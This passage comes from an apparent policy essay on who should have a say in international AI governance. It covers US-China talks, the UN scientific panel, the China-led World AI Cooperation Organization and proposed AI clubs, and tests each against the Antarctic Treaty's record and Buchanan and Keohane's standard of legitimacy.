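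The formal dialogue was a separate meeting that both governments had confirmed for 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as planned for that month, but whether the meeting took place is unclear. Bessent had said he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested a more ambitious agenda. China and the United States would first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens to a side that fails to report. It also proposed letting more countries be heard in the talks, since all of society would bear the consequences.

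No third country takes part in this dialogue between the United States and China. If the two agreed on a definition of a serious incident, it would still matter a great deal elsewhere, because their companies supply most of the world's leading AI models. Other governments could adopt a different definition, but they would have trouble getting the developers to report to them.

### How many countries take part

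The best-known count of who belongs to these groups comes from the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts appointed by the Secretary-General. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), it looked at seven initiatives outside the UN:

- the OECD's AI principles;
- the G20's AI principles;
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention;
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI;
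- a statement by G7 ministers;
- the declarations of the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul (two initiatives).

Seven countries had taken part in all seven international AI governance initiatives, and 118, mostly in the global South, had taken part in none. The other 68 of the UN's 193 members had taken part in some but not all.

The seven countries were the members of the G7. Only they could join a statement by G7 ministers, so the first figure could not have been higher. The figure of 118 is much more informative. Still, most of these texts are voluntary, so a country that did not sign the Bletchley declaration lost no legal right, though it missed the chance to influence the wording and get to know the officials who would write the next text.

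The count is also two years old. More than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi AI summit's declaration in February 2026, and 29 signed the agreement for the World AI Cooperation Organization in July. About twenty of those 29 seem to have belonged to none of the seven earlier initiatives. Many countries that the advisory body counted as left out now belong to at least one initiative, though mostly not to the groups that include the United States.

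Computing power is distributed even less evenly. Researchers at Oxford University found data centres specialised for AI in only 32 countries, *The New York Times* reported in June 2025. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. A country can therefore host a large data centre and have little control over who uses it.

The United States, for example, has used export controls to restrict sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. It has now also moved to stop Chinese companies from renting high-end chips in third countries' data centres, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. The new rules followed allegations that a Singaporean data centre operator had diverted restricted chips to China.

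Such controls had already affected Malaysia. The United States pressed it to watch shipments of American chips more closely, and in July 2025 the Malaysian government began requiring a permit to export or trans-ship them. Malaysia was using its own rule to enforce a policy made in Washington.

None of the voluntary codes reaches as far into other countries as export controls do. China's foreign ministry called the abuse of export controls "unpopular", and it probably is with many of the governments that have to comply with them. But Gulf News also reports that China has proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack or were trained on sensitive data.

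### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

Every UN member can take part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created the Dialogue and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in a resolution it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

The panel has forty experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may have the same nationality or work for the same institution, so the United States and China cannot fill it with their own researchers, although they have far more than most countries. Each year the panel must summarise the evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. Its reports are meant to be relevant to policy without telling governments what to do.

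Consensus broke down over the appointments in February 2026, when the Assembly approved the Secretary-General's forty candidates by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Many American allies voted in favour. About seventy members did not vote, so support was broad but far from universal.

The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, had already told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Speaking in Shenzhen, Trump also opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA.

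This exaggerates the panel's power, because its forty scientists write a summary and control nothing. The worry makes more sense if it is about later negotiations over binding rules, when governments could cite the panel's findings as they have cited those of the UN's climate panel. The United States would then find it harder to dispute the science.

The Assembly scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. It asked the chairs to summarise what governments and others said, and gave the meetings no power to adopt rules. Small countries can speak at the meetings, but nobody has to act on what they say. This limited mandate probably helps explain why the resolution passed without a vote in 2025.

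### What other countries have asked for

India has mainly asked for access. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said governance was also about "ensuring access to all, especially in the Global South", which he said was short of computing power, talent, data and money. When India hosted the next summit a year later, it made "Democratizing AI Resources" one of the seven themes.

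The New Delhi declaration was voluntary, and both the United States and China endorsed it. At the same summit, Kratsios again rejected global governance of AI. His government could evidently accept general language about wider access as long as it created no institution with authority over American companies. That week India joined Pax Silica, an American supply group, while also asking for AI resources for everyone. This is a sensible policy for a country that needs chips, but it may make India a less convincing spokesman for countries with no such offer.

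China has asked for a larger say in AI rules. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and China proposed a new organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it in Shanghai, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*).

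The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) will have its headquarters in Shanghai. Its founding agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter and to "extensive consultation, joint contribution, and shared benefits", according to a Shanghai government report, *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Of the 29 signatories, ten are African and twelve are Asian, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The other seven are in Latin America and eastern Europe.

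No major Western democracy signed. The Rio Times' *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* describes Brazil's membership as a hedge, because Brazil is also working on a law modelled on the EU's approach. Several other members are probably hedging too. Chinese officials say countries can join whatever their political system and values, and Xi has promised developing countries thousands of training places.

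The organisation's membership is apparently growing. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members*, a blog post by Mchunu (2026), reports that the foreign ministry gave the number of founding members as 38 at a briefing in November. The ministry also said China was taking the lead in ratifying the agreement and that the organisation would concentrate on practical cooperation and training in the global South.

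WAICO is more open than the G7, but it is not a neutral alternative, because China proposed it, hosts it and has far more AI capability than any other known member. The smaller members' influence will depend on how the organisation makes decisions and who funds it, and its stated aims don't specify either.

Malaysia joined the Antarctic Treaty only in 2011, but it appears to be a founder of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* includes it in a full list of the 29. Supercar Blondie is an entertainment site and a weak source, but its list agrees with AsiaOne's regional totals. Malaysia has also worked through its own region, chairing the Association of Southeast Asian Nations in 2025, when the group's leaders backed a regional AI safety network.

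Ethiopia also signed the WAICO agreement. Its technology ministry said membership reflected a "growing commitment to artificial intelligence, digital transformation and international technology cooperation", according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). The statement is standard diplomatic language and contains no complaint about who makes the rules.

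African governments have been more specific about money. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, they proposed a $60 billion fund to build up AI on the continent. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy also stresses development and the use of AI for African needs. Resources understandably come first, since a seat on a body that writes safety tests would do little for a country whose researchers cannot get chips or reliable electricity. But if a government asks only for resources, suppliers may attach conditions it had no part in writing.

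### Certifying countries

Several researchers have designed clubs with much stronger powers than any existing group. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whole countries. Their plan leaves out military AI.

The organisation would set minimum standards for how governments regulate AI. Each government would write those standards into its own law and supervise the companies on its territory. The organisation would check whether each government was doing this properly. It would not license companies or approve individual models itself.

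Members would enforce certification through trade. They would ban imports of goods if any part of the supply chain used AI from an uncertified country, and would refuse to export specialised chips and other important AI inputs to such countries. The plan drew partly on civil aviation, where an international body audits how well governments oversee air safety, and one country can restrict flights from another that falls short.

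A country outside this system could keep its own laws, but it would lose customers and chips until it met the standards. Judging countries by these standards is fairer than judging them by wealth or alliances, as long as the inspectors apply the standards evenly. A poor country would still have to pay for competent regulators, since even a government with no large AI company would need them to earn a certificate.

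The import ban would be hard to apply. Companies now use AI to design, advertise and transport all sorts of products, and customs officers could hardly trace every case. Members would probably have to limit the ban to a few products or services. The chip controls are more practical because so few companies make advanced chips.

### Chips in return for safety rules

The United States and its allies control most of the supply chain for advanced chips. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the American lawyer O'Keefe proposed that they use this control to build a club whose members would commit to regulating their own most advanced AI, sharing its benefits with one another, and keeping non-members from undercutting them. The title refers to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology.

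The countries that control the chips would have most of the power to set the terms. Other countries could join by accepting the safety rules and would get a share of the benefits. Those that refused would have trouble buying enough chips to compete.

This plan offers newcomers more than the certification scheme does, because it makes sharing a duty rather than leaving it to trade. But a promise to share future benefits is hard to enforce. A country could give up its freedom to develop AI as it likes, then find that the leading members disagree about what they owe it. The plan also depends on the chip monopoly lasting, but Gulf News reports that Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, is training its next main model on its own chips.

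### A draft agreement led by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, has proposed the strictest club. Its researchers believe that an AI far more capable than humans could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and Abeyta, sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China.

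The draft limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Members would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. By common estimates, OpenAI used about twenty times the upper limit to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The agreement would therefore stop the development of larger models almost everywhere, but people could keep using existing AI.

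Members would also have to keep track of their chips. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s, a common AI chip, would have to go to a facility that inspectors could monitor. The threshold is so low that many universities and medium-sized companies would exceed it. A technical body would run the monitoring. The draft also bans research that could lead to superintelligence or make cheating easier.

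Other countries could join, and the two leading powers would want them to, because a hidden data centre anywhere could defeat the coalition's purpose. In return for accepting inspections and limits on research, a country would keep access to AI that the coalition considered safe, and would have some assurance that its rivals were under the same limits. A country that stayed outside would still be constrained by the rules in practice, because the coalition would try to keep chips from it and could take stronger action if it seemed to be building a prohibited system.

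The case for such strict rules depends on how likely the disaster is. If one country's mistake could kill everyone, other countries have a strong reason to prevent it, whether or not that country has signed anything. If the danger is much smaller or further off, the draft would give two governments great power over everyone else's research for little benefit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, said of the actual talks between Washington and Beijing that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

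## How far the Antarctic comparison holds for AI

The AI clubs with the strongest powers have only been proposed, while the Antarctic Treaty has a record of more than sixty years. Few writers on AI seem to have used that record. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars who propose new AI institutions take their models from civil aviation, climate science, the physics laboratory CERN, health partnerships, financial standard-setters and arms control.

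*What exactly would an international AI treaty say*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, describes the 1959 Antarctic Treaty as the first to deal with nuclear weapons, though it only kept tests and waste out of one place. The essay likens it to AI treaties that do something worthwhile without preventing a global catastrophe. This is a fair warning about modest treaties, but it doesn't address who gets a vote. Any lesson about membership is therefore an inference from the histories of the Antarctic Treaty and AI governance, and the second is very short.

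### A test of the right to rule

In 1984 Malaysia's delegate asked what authority the consultative parties had to decide Antarctica's future. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) developed a way to answer such questions for bodies like the World Trade Organization. They distinguish having the right to rule from being widely believed to have it. In their view, an institution has the right if its officials have moral grounds for making rules and securing compliance, and if the people subject to the rules have a reason to follow them, or at least not to obstruct them, even when they dislike a particular rule.

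This is a lower standard than justice. Governments disagree about what justice requires, and a world that waited for fully just institutions would have none to improve. In plain terms, the standard comes down to five conditions:

- **Minimal moral acceptability:** the institution does not keep violating the least disputed human rights, such as physical security, freedom from slavery and subsistence.
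- **Comparative benefit:** it provides something people could not get without it, and no feasible alternative would do much better at a reasonable cost of switching.
- **Institutional integrity:** it roughly follows its own procedures and pursues the goals it claims to have.
- **Democratic consent:** democracies that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to it.
- **Accountability and openness to challenge:** outsiders can find out what it does, criticise it and dispute whom it should answer to.

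An institution that falls short on benefit or integrity may still deserve support if the alternatives are bad enough and it is able and willing to improve.

Accountability takes more than publishing documents. Somebody must have standards, the information to apply them, and a way to penalize failure. It also matters who that is. Buchanan and Keohane point out that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors.

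They reject two simpler tests that governments used in the Antarctic debates. The first holds that an institution is legitimate if states freely agreed to it. But state consent proves little, because many governments abuse their own citizens and weak states often have little real choice about joining. The second requires every state to agree, which would give tyrannies a veto. Neither the treaty states' argument that anyone was free to join nor Malaysia's appeal to vote counts in the General Assembly could therefore settle the matter.

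Scholars dispute this standard too. Schaffer (2010) criticises it at length in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*. One worry is that it gives special weight to democracies, which tend to be richer than other countries. Buchanan and Keohane acknowledge the problem and rely partly on scrutiny by campaigners, researchers and other outsiders to correct it.

### Antarctica under the test

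The treaty easily meets the minimal moral condition, because the consultative parties did not rule a population under it. Apartheid was a grave injustice, but the South African government carried it out at home, not through the treaty.

The benefit was also clear when Malaysia raised its challenge, because by then hostile superpowers had kept a continent free of weapons for two decades. No critic had an alternative that would obviously have done better. Antigua's plan for a wider authority might have been an improvement, but nobody knew whether the states with territorial claims would accept it.

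The case is somewhat weaker today. *Decisions at the end of the world* (van Elteren, 2026) traced how 6,368 meeting papers related to the 793 formal decisions the parties adopted between 1961 and 2025. Every binding measure since 2015 concerns a particular site, such as a protected area. In 2026 China, with Russian support, blocked special protection for the emperor penguin, although an overwhelming majority of the parties wanted it. The parties still keep the peace, which matters a great deal, but they now struggle to agree on much else that is binding.

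The parties' record on integrity is mixed. In 2005 they adopted rules on liability for environmental damage, but the rules have still not entered into force. They have also let a war in Europe affect who gets a vote, even though the treaty's test for a vote is research. These are failures, though probably not the egregious kind that Buchanan and Keohane had in mind.

The consent of democracies helped the treaty states' case more than their critics admitted. India was the world's largest democracy, so if legitimacy depends on democratic consent, its decision to join the treaty in 1983 counted for more than the votes of the many dictatorships in the General Assembly's majority.

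Malaysia's complaint was strongest on accountability. Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution is illegitimate if it persistently withholds what outsiders need to judge it, and the closed minerals talks invited that presumption. The parties have since released enough for outside researchers such as van Elteren to follow their decisions, but outsiders often can't tell who blocked a proposal. In one part of van Elteren's study, the records show that the meeting failed to agree on only 41 of 1,595 working papers, and van Elteren warns that objections often go unrecorded.

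The consultative parties thus had a good claim to run their stations and keep the continent peaceful, but a much weaker one to write mining rules in private. The Interpreter, the Lowy Institute's magazine, still traces weaknesses in the system to Cold War compromises and colonial-era assumptions.

### An AI club under the test

Buchanan and Keohane were writing about institutions that attach consequences to their rules, which would include a club that certified countries or rationed chips but hardly a voluntary code for AI companies. The seabed declaration became binding in time, and supporters of voluntary codes may hope that these will too, but the Antarctic record is less encouraging. Since 1995 the treaty parties have adopted both binding measures and non-binding resolutions, and van Elteren found no case in which they turned one of those resolutions into a binding measure.

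A club that only set standards for testing AI would easily meet the minimal moral condition. One that could cut a country off from AI would have to be more careful, particularly if the country's hospitals or food suppliers had come to depend on it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would reduce this danger by letting people keep using existing AI.

Comparative benefit would be harder to establish for a new AI club than in Antarctica, because the club would be asking other countries to accept burdens before it had achieved anything. It would have to rely on evidence about the danger and show that governments could not deal with that danger separately. If the evidence were strong, other countries would have good reason to tolerate an imperfect club for a while.

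An AI club's integrity would depend largely on how the members treated their own companies. Buchanan and Keohane cite research finding that the International Monetary Fund in the 1990s relaxed its conditions for borrowers with rich and powerful patrons. An AI club would fail in the same way if it denied chips to outsiders for safety reasons but let its members' companies break the limits it imposed on others.

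Openness would be difficult for an AI club because some information about AI is dangerous. Buchanan and Keohane allow exceptions to transparency but want a strong presumption in its favour. A club could keep secret the details of a test for whether a model helps people make a biological weapon. It would have far less justification for hiding that it required the test, why it required it, or which members objected.

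### Arguments for and against a small club

The practical case for a small club is that a few governments could reach most of the AI companies that matter. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that international rules could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between six and 59 manufacturers. *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* predicts that the rest of the world would follow once China and the United States led.

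That prediction is optimistic, because in Antarctica most outsiders had no means of doing anything else. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) suggests that the best argument for including more states may be that rules have to be global to be effective, since people who want to evade them can move or hide their location. If ten countries banned a type of AI training, a company that wanted to do it would have a reason to look for a country that still allowed it.

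Supporters of a small club can reply that the company would still need chips. Persuasion's *Time for a global moratorium on superintelligence* argues that a group of countries could deter others with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. This might well work, but it depends on help from governments outside the club. The United States needed Malaysia's help to monitor shipments of US chips, and a government that has no say in the rules may not enforce them carefully.

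The argument that a small club would act faster is weaker than it looks. Chatham House, the London policy institute, warns that UN negotiations can weaken a text until everyone accepts it. But it also blames much of the present deadlock on the United States and China, and even a club of only those two could deadlock. The Antarctic group has 29 voting members, and Kelly argues in *Antarctica beyond Consensus* that states increasingly use its consensus rule to delay and block decisions. A larger club that voted by majority could easily be faster than a small one that needed everyone to agree.

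Secrecy is a better reason to keep some meetings small. It would be reckless to give 193 governments the details of how a model might help someone make a pathogen. However, this only justifies limiting who sees the details. Members of parliament can vote on a defence budget without seeing missile designs, and governments could likewise vote on whether companies must test for a danger without learning how to cause it.

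A club's members must also be able to do what they promise. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, from the research institute Forethought, proposes a club designed largely around this requirement. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply. Members would invest in a joint project, receive a share of the returns and ban the most advanced training runs everywhere else. Other countries could join by invitation, but not as founders.

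This plan aims partly to stop the leading country from sliding into dictatorship, and preventing that would benefit people far outside the club. But the club's members would also profit from a monopoly that they enforced. Malaysia's objection to self-appointed trustees applies here too. As with Antarctic minerals, investors would reply that nobody will pay for the project without a return. That may justify paying them, but not giving them sole control over the rules.

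Choosing the founders would be contentious too. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) notes that deciding which countries are "AI-leading" is not straightforward. Organisers might consider technical ability, research facilities, governance experience or geographical balance, and each would produce a different list. A country left off the list might also lose interest in the process.

Critics of small clubs care most about the people who would have no say. *The prerequisite for AI global governance* argues that a few actors control AI's powers while billions of people have no meaningful part in decisions that shape their lives. In July 2026, *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) reported from Penang, Malaysia, on a joint statement by two networks from the developing world. The networks denounced the emerging AI order as "lacking legitimacy" and called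 for a "South-led" approach.

Buchanan and Keohane offer a partial answer. They think weak states generally have less to fear from powerful states acting within an institution than from the same states acting outside one. If so, even a flawed club might serve Malaysia better than letting Washington and Beijing do as they please. That gives outsiders a good reason to tolerate a club, but it doesn't justify excluding them.

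Wider participation is at least possible. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that states' participation in the smaller AI groups varied with their economic status and interest in the subject. The universal membership of the UN's main bodies did not appear to limit participation. It is harder to know whether so many governments could agree on anything demanding. The case for a small group is therefore much stronger when its members are working out how to test AI, or limiting what their own companies do, than when they are imposing costs on everyone else.

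### What a vote should require

The obvious AI equivalent of the Antarctic research test would be to require members to run a large computing cluster, since a country that runs one knows something about the technology and has something to regulate. But this requirement could defeat the purpose of the club.

Suppose eight states want to slow the growth of the most powerful AI systems, and they offer a vote in their club to any state with at least 50,000 advanced chips. All the numbers in this example are invented. Five more governments want a vote, so each pays for a cluster of 50,000 chips. The club has gained five members, but the world has 250,000 more chips devoted to advanced AI and five more places where somebody could build a dangerous system.

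The Antarctic rule was less perverse because the treaty states wanted more research. The rule probably encouraged some governments to build stations, though this is hard to prove. At worst, it wasted some money and put more buildings on the ice.

The eight states could instead give a vote to any government that declared every site with more than 1,000 advanced chips and let inspectors in at seven days' notice. A country without such a site could qualify by letting inspectors check that it had none. The table compares the two rules for four imaginary countries.

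| Country | Advanced chips | Accepts inspection | Vote if the club requires 50,000 chips | Vote if the club requires inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 80,000 | No | Yes | No |
| Brell | 80,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Corva | 5,000 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dorn | None | Yes | No | Yes |

Requiring members to have chips rewards Arden, the country the club should worry about most, with membership and shuts out Corva and Dorn, which have agreed to everything the club asked. Requiring members to accept inspection instead would admit Corva and Dorn and exclude Arden. Accepting inspection is also much cheaper for a poor country than acquiring chips, which addresses Malaysia's old complaint that few states could afford to qualify.

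However, Dorn gives up almost nothing for its vote. If sixty countries like it joined, they could outvote the eight with large clusters and impose limits on them without giving up anything themselves. One possible remedy comes from the 1988 minerals convention, whose committees needed separate majorities of claimants and non-claimants. An AI club could likewise require five of the eight states with large clusters and 31 of the other sixty to approve each rule. Neither group could then impose rules on the other, but the club would find it harder to agree on any rule.

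A more serious difficulty is that the most important countries, China and the United States, might refuse inspection. A rule that excluded both would be fair but nearly useless. Chatham House says that China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to its companies' training processes or confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model). The think tank also sees no incentive for the United States to limit its own companies through an international agreement. The talks that the two countries began in September 2026 have produced no public agreement on inspection.

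Inspectors could begin with less intrusive checks, such as counting chips and measuring a site's electricity use. Governments would find this easier to accept, but it would reveal less about what the chips were doing. The club might have to start with these checks and add stricter ones later.

The Strategist reports that Spain has recently proposed an Antarctic station that the treaty parties would set up and run together. An AI club could likewise build one shared cluster, where its smaller members would help test models. They would gain the expertise that a vote arguably requires, and the club would need far fewer chips than if each country built its own cluster.

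Whichever rule the club chose should also apply to its founders. The original Antarctic members have permanent votes, but if an AI club relied on inspection, a founder that turned inspectors away should lose its vote. The United States and China would probably resist this, but if founders were exempt, the rule would bind only the countries that mattered least.

### Where the two cases differ

Antarctica has no permanent population, so the treaty states could govern it without governing anyone's daily life. AI affects people in every country, so countries outside a governance club would have a much stronger case for a say than Malaysia had. This also weakens the claim that a few experienced states can manage AI for everyone.

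Antarctica's environment also made the treaty states' task easier. *Can Antarctica serve as a model for international cooperation on the moon?*, in which Black presents the findings of a study by the research organisation RAND, says that the continent's extreme conditions and remoteness naturally limit what people do there. An AI club would have no such help, because people can copy software and use it almost anywhere. To achieve the same restraint, it would need stricter rules than the Antarctic Treaty's, and stricter rules would need a better justification.

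The Antarctic approach did not suit even the Arctic. Wilson Center's *Antarctic Arms Control at 60* reports that in 2008 five Arctic states, including the United States and Russia, rejected the idea of a comprehensive new treaty for the Arctic Ocean. They already had interests and arrangements there that they did not want to replace. Governments have far more invested in AI than they had in Antarctica in 1959, so a similar treaty would be much harder to achieve.

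Nobody has ever mined Antarctica commercially, and nobody is expected to in the coming decades, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Re-emergence of Common Heritage of Humankind*. When the parties banned mining, they gave up income they might never have had. AI companies already earn a great deal, which makes a ban harder to agree on and keep but strengthens the case for sharing the benefits. Malaysia was arguing over undiscovered oil, whereas a government today can point to products that people already use and pay for.

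An even more important difference is that outsiders would have more power over an AI club. The treaty states could ignore the General Assembly for a decade because it could not keep their ships or scientists out of Antarctica. Countries outside an AI club could refuse to buy its members' products, withhold minerals or attract their engineers. Taiwan is the clearest example. Forethought leaves it out of the founding group, yet the Taiwanese company TSMC makes many of the chips that advanced AI depends on.

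Countries outside an AI club can also form their own group. One example is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Tech Policy Press' *The world must decide how to govern AI* describes as emphasising the concerns of developing countries. The critics of the Antarctic Treaty had no such option. An AI club therefore has a practical reason to include more countries, even if its members care little about fairness.

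Some outsiders have more of this power than others. A country with a large market or a rare mineral can bargain, but a poor country with neither is in much the same position as Antigua in 1983. A club could win over the powerful outsiders one at a time and leave the rest out, much as the Antarctic group admitted India and Brazil while most African states remained outside.

Some outsiders could do harm as well as bargain with an AI club. In the 1980s few countries outside the Antarctic Treaty could have damaged Antarctica, but a single company or laboratory might one day build a dangerous AI system in a country that had joined no AI agreement. This risk is one of the best arguments for enforcing some rules against states that never agreed to them. It is also a reason to listen to those states before enforcing the rules, since inspectors would need their cooperation.

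Another difference is that governments ran the Antarctic expeditions and could usually carry out what they promised. Chatham House says that, outside China, private companies facing little regulation make the most consequential decisions about AI. When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than the major private laboratories spend in a week. Governments in a club might agree on a limit but be unable to tell whether a company was observing it.

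This weakens one of the main arguments for a small club, which is that its members can carry out what they agree. Giving companies seats would be an awkward solution. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) notes that international organisations are often unsuited to direct participation by private companies, and often firmly opposed to it. The companies would also help write their own rules. A better model is the 1988 minerals convention, which required a state to sponsor each operator and made the operator liable for damage. Under a similar rule for AI, each member would have to answer to the others for the companies on its territory.

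### What a club could offer outsiders

The Antarctic parties let non-voting members attend their meetings from 1983, and an AI club could easily do the same for countries outside it. Observers learn what is coming and can object before a decision is final. In Antarctica they had little means of making the voting members listen. Some observers of an AI club could threaten to withhold a market or a mineral, so attending would be more useful to them. The poorest countries would gain least, especially if they could not spare officials to attend.

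Publishing decisions would help countries that could not send anyone to the meetings. The Antarctic archive shows that a list of adopted rules is not enough, because it rarely reveals who blocked other proposals. An AI club should also publish failed proposals, objections and the reasons for its decisions, and let outsiders comment on drafts, a practice Buchanan and Keohane recommend adapting from national regulators. They also stress that somebody independent has to check and explain the material, as environmental groups have done for Antarctica. These practices would place little burden on members, though governments might bargain more rigidly knowing the public would read their positions.

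Sharing benefits would appeal to many governments more than either of these. Chatham House says developing countries often put access to computing power and data ahead of regulation. According to CADE's *Global South groups call for greater equity in international AI governance*, the networks that issued the July statement argue that their countries supply labour, natural resources and energy to the AI industry without a proportional return. They want a principle from climate diplomacy, "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every country has duties but richer ones do more. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also criticises present arrangements for not reflecting this principle.

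If members shared profits only in proportion to investment, as Forethought's plan suggests, countries without money to invest would get nothing. Cheap computing time or help with testing would reach them more directly. But benefits can't replace a say in the club's decisions. A club that could withdraw benefits from any government that complained would discourage criticism, and might become less accountable.

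Reporting to the UN is the remedy closest to what Malaysia wanted. The treaty states eventually sent information to the General Assembly but never accepted that they had to answer to it. The policy brief *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), from the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, proposes using the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue to connect the results of AI summits to UN discussions. A club could go further by replying in writing to the panel's findings and sending officials to answer questions at the Dialogue.

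The UN could not force the club to change anything, and the United States already objects to the panel. Some UN members would also use the occasion mainly to attack their rivals. Still, a public refusal to answer would be embarrassing, and damage to reputation is one of the few sanctions that poorer countries could help to impose. *Advancing a Global Framework* suggests continuous assessments of how far each country takes part in AI governance, partly to discourage governments from walking out. These assessments could cover whether a club's members keep their own rules, which outsiders would need to know before agreeing to follow those rules.
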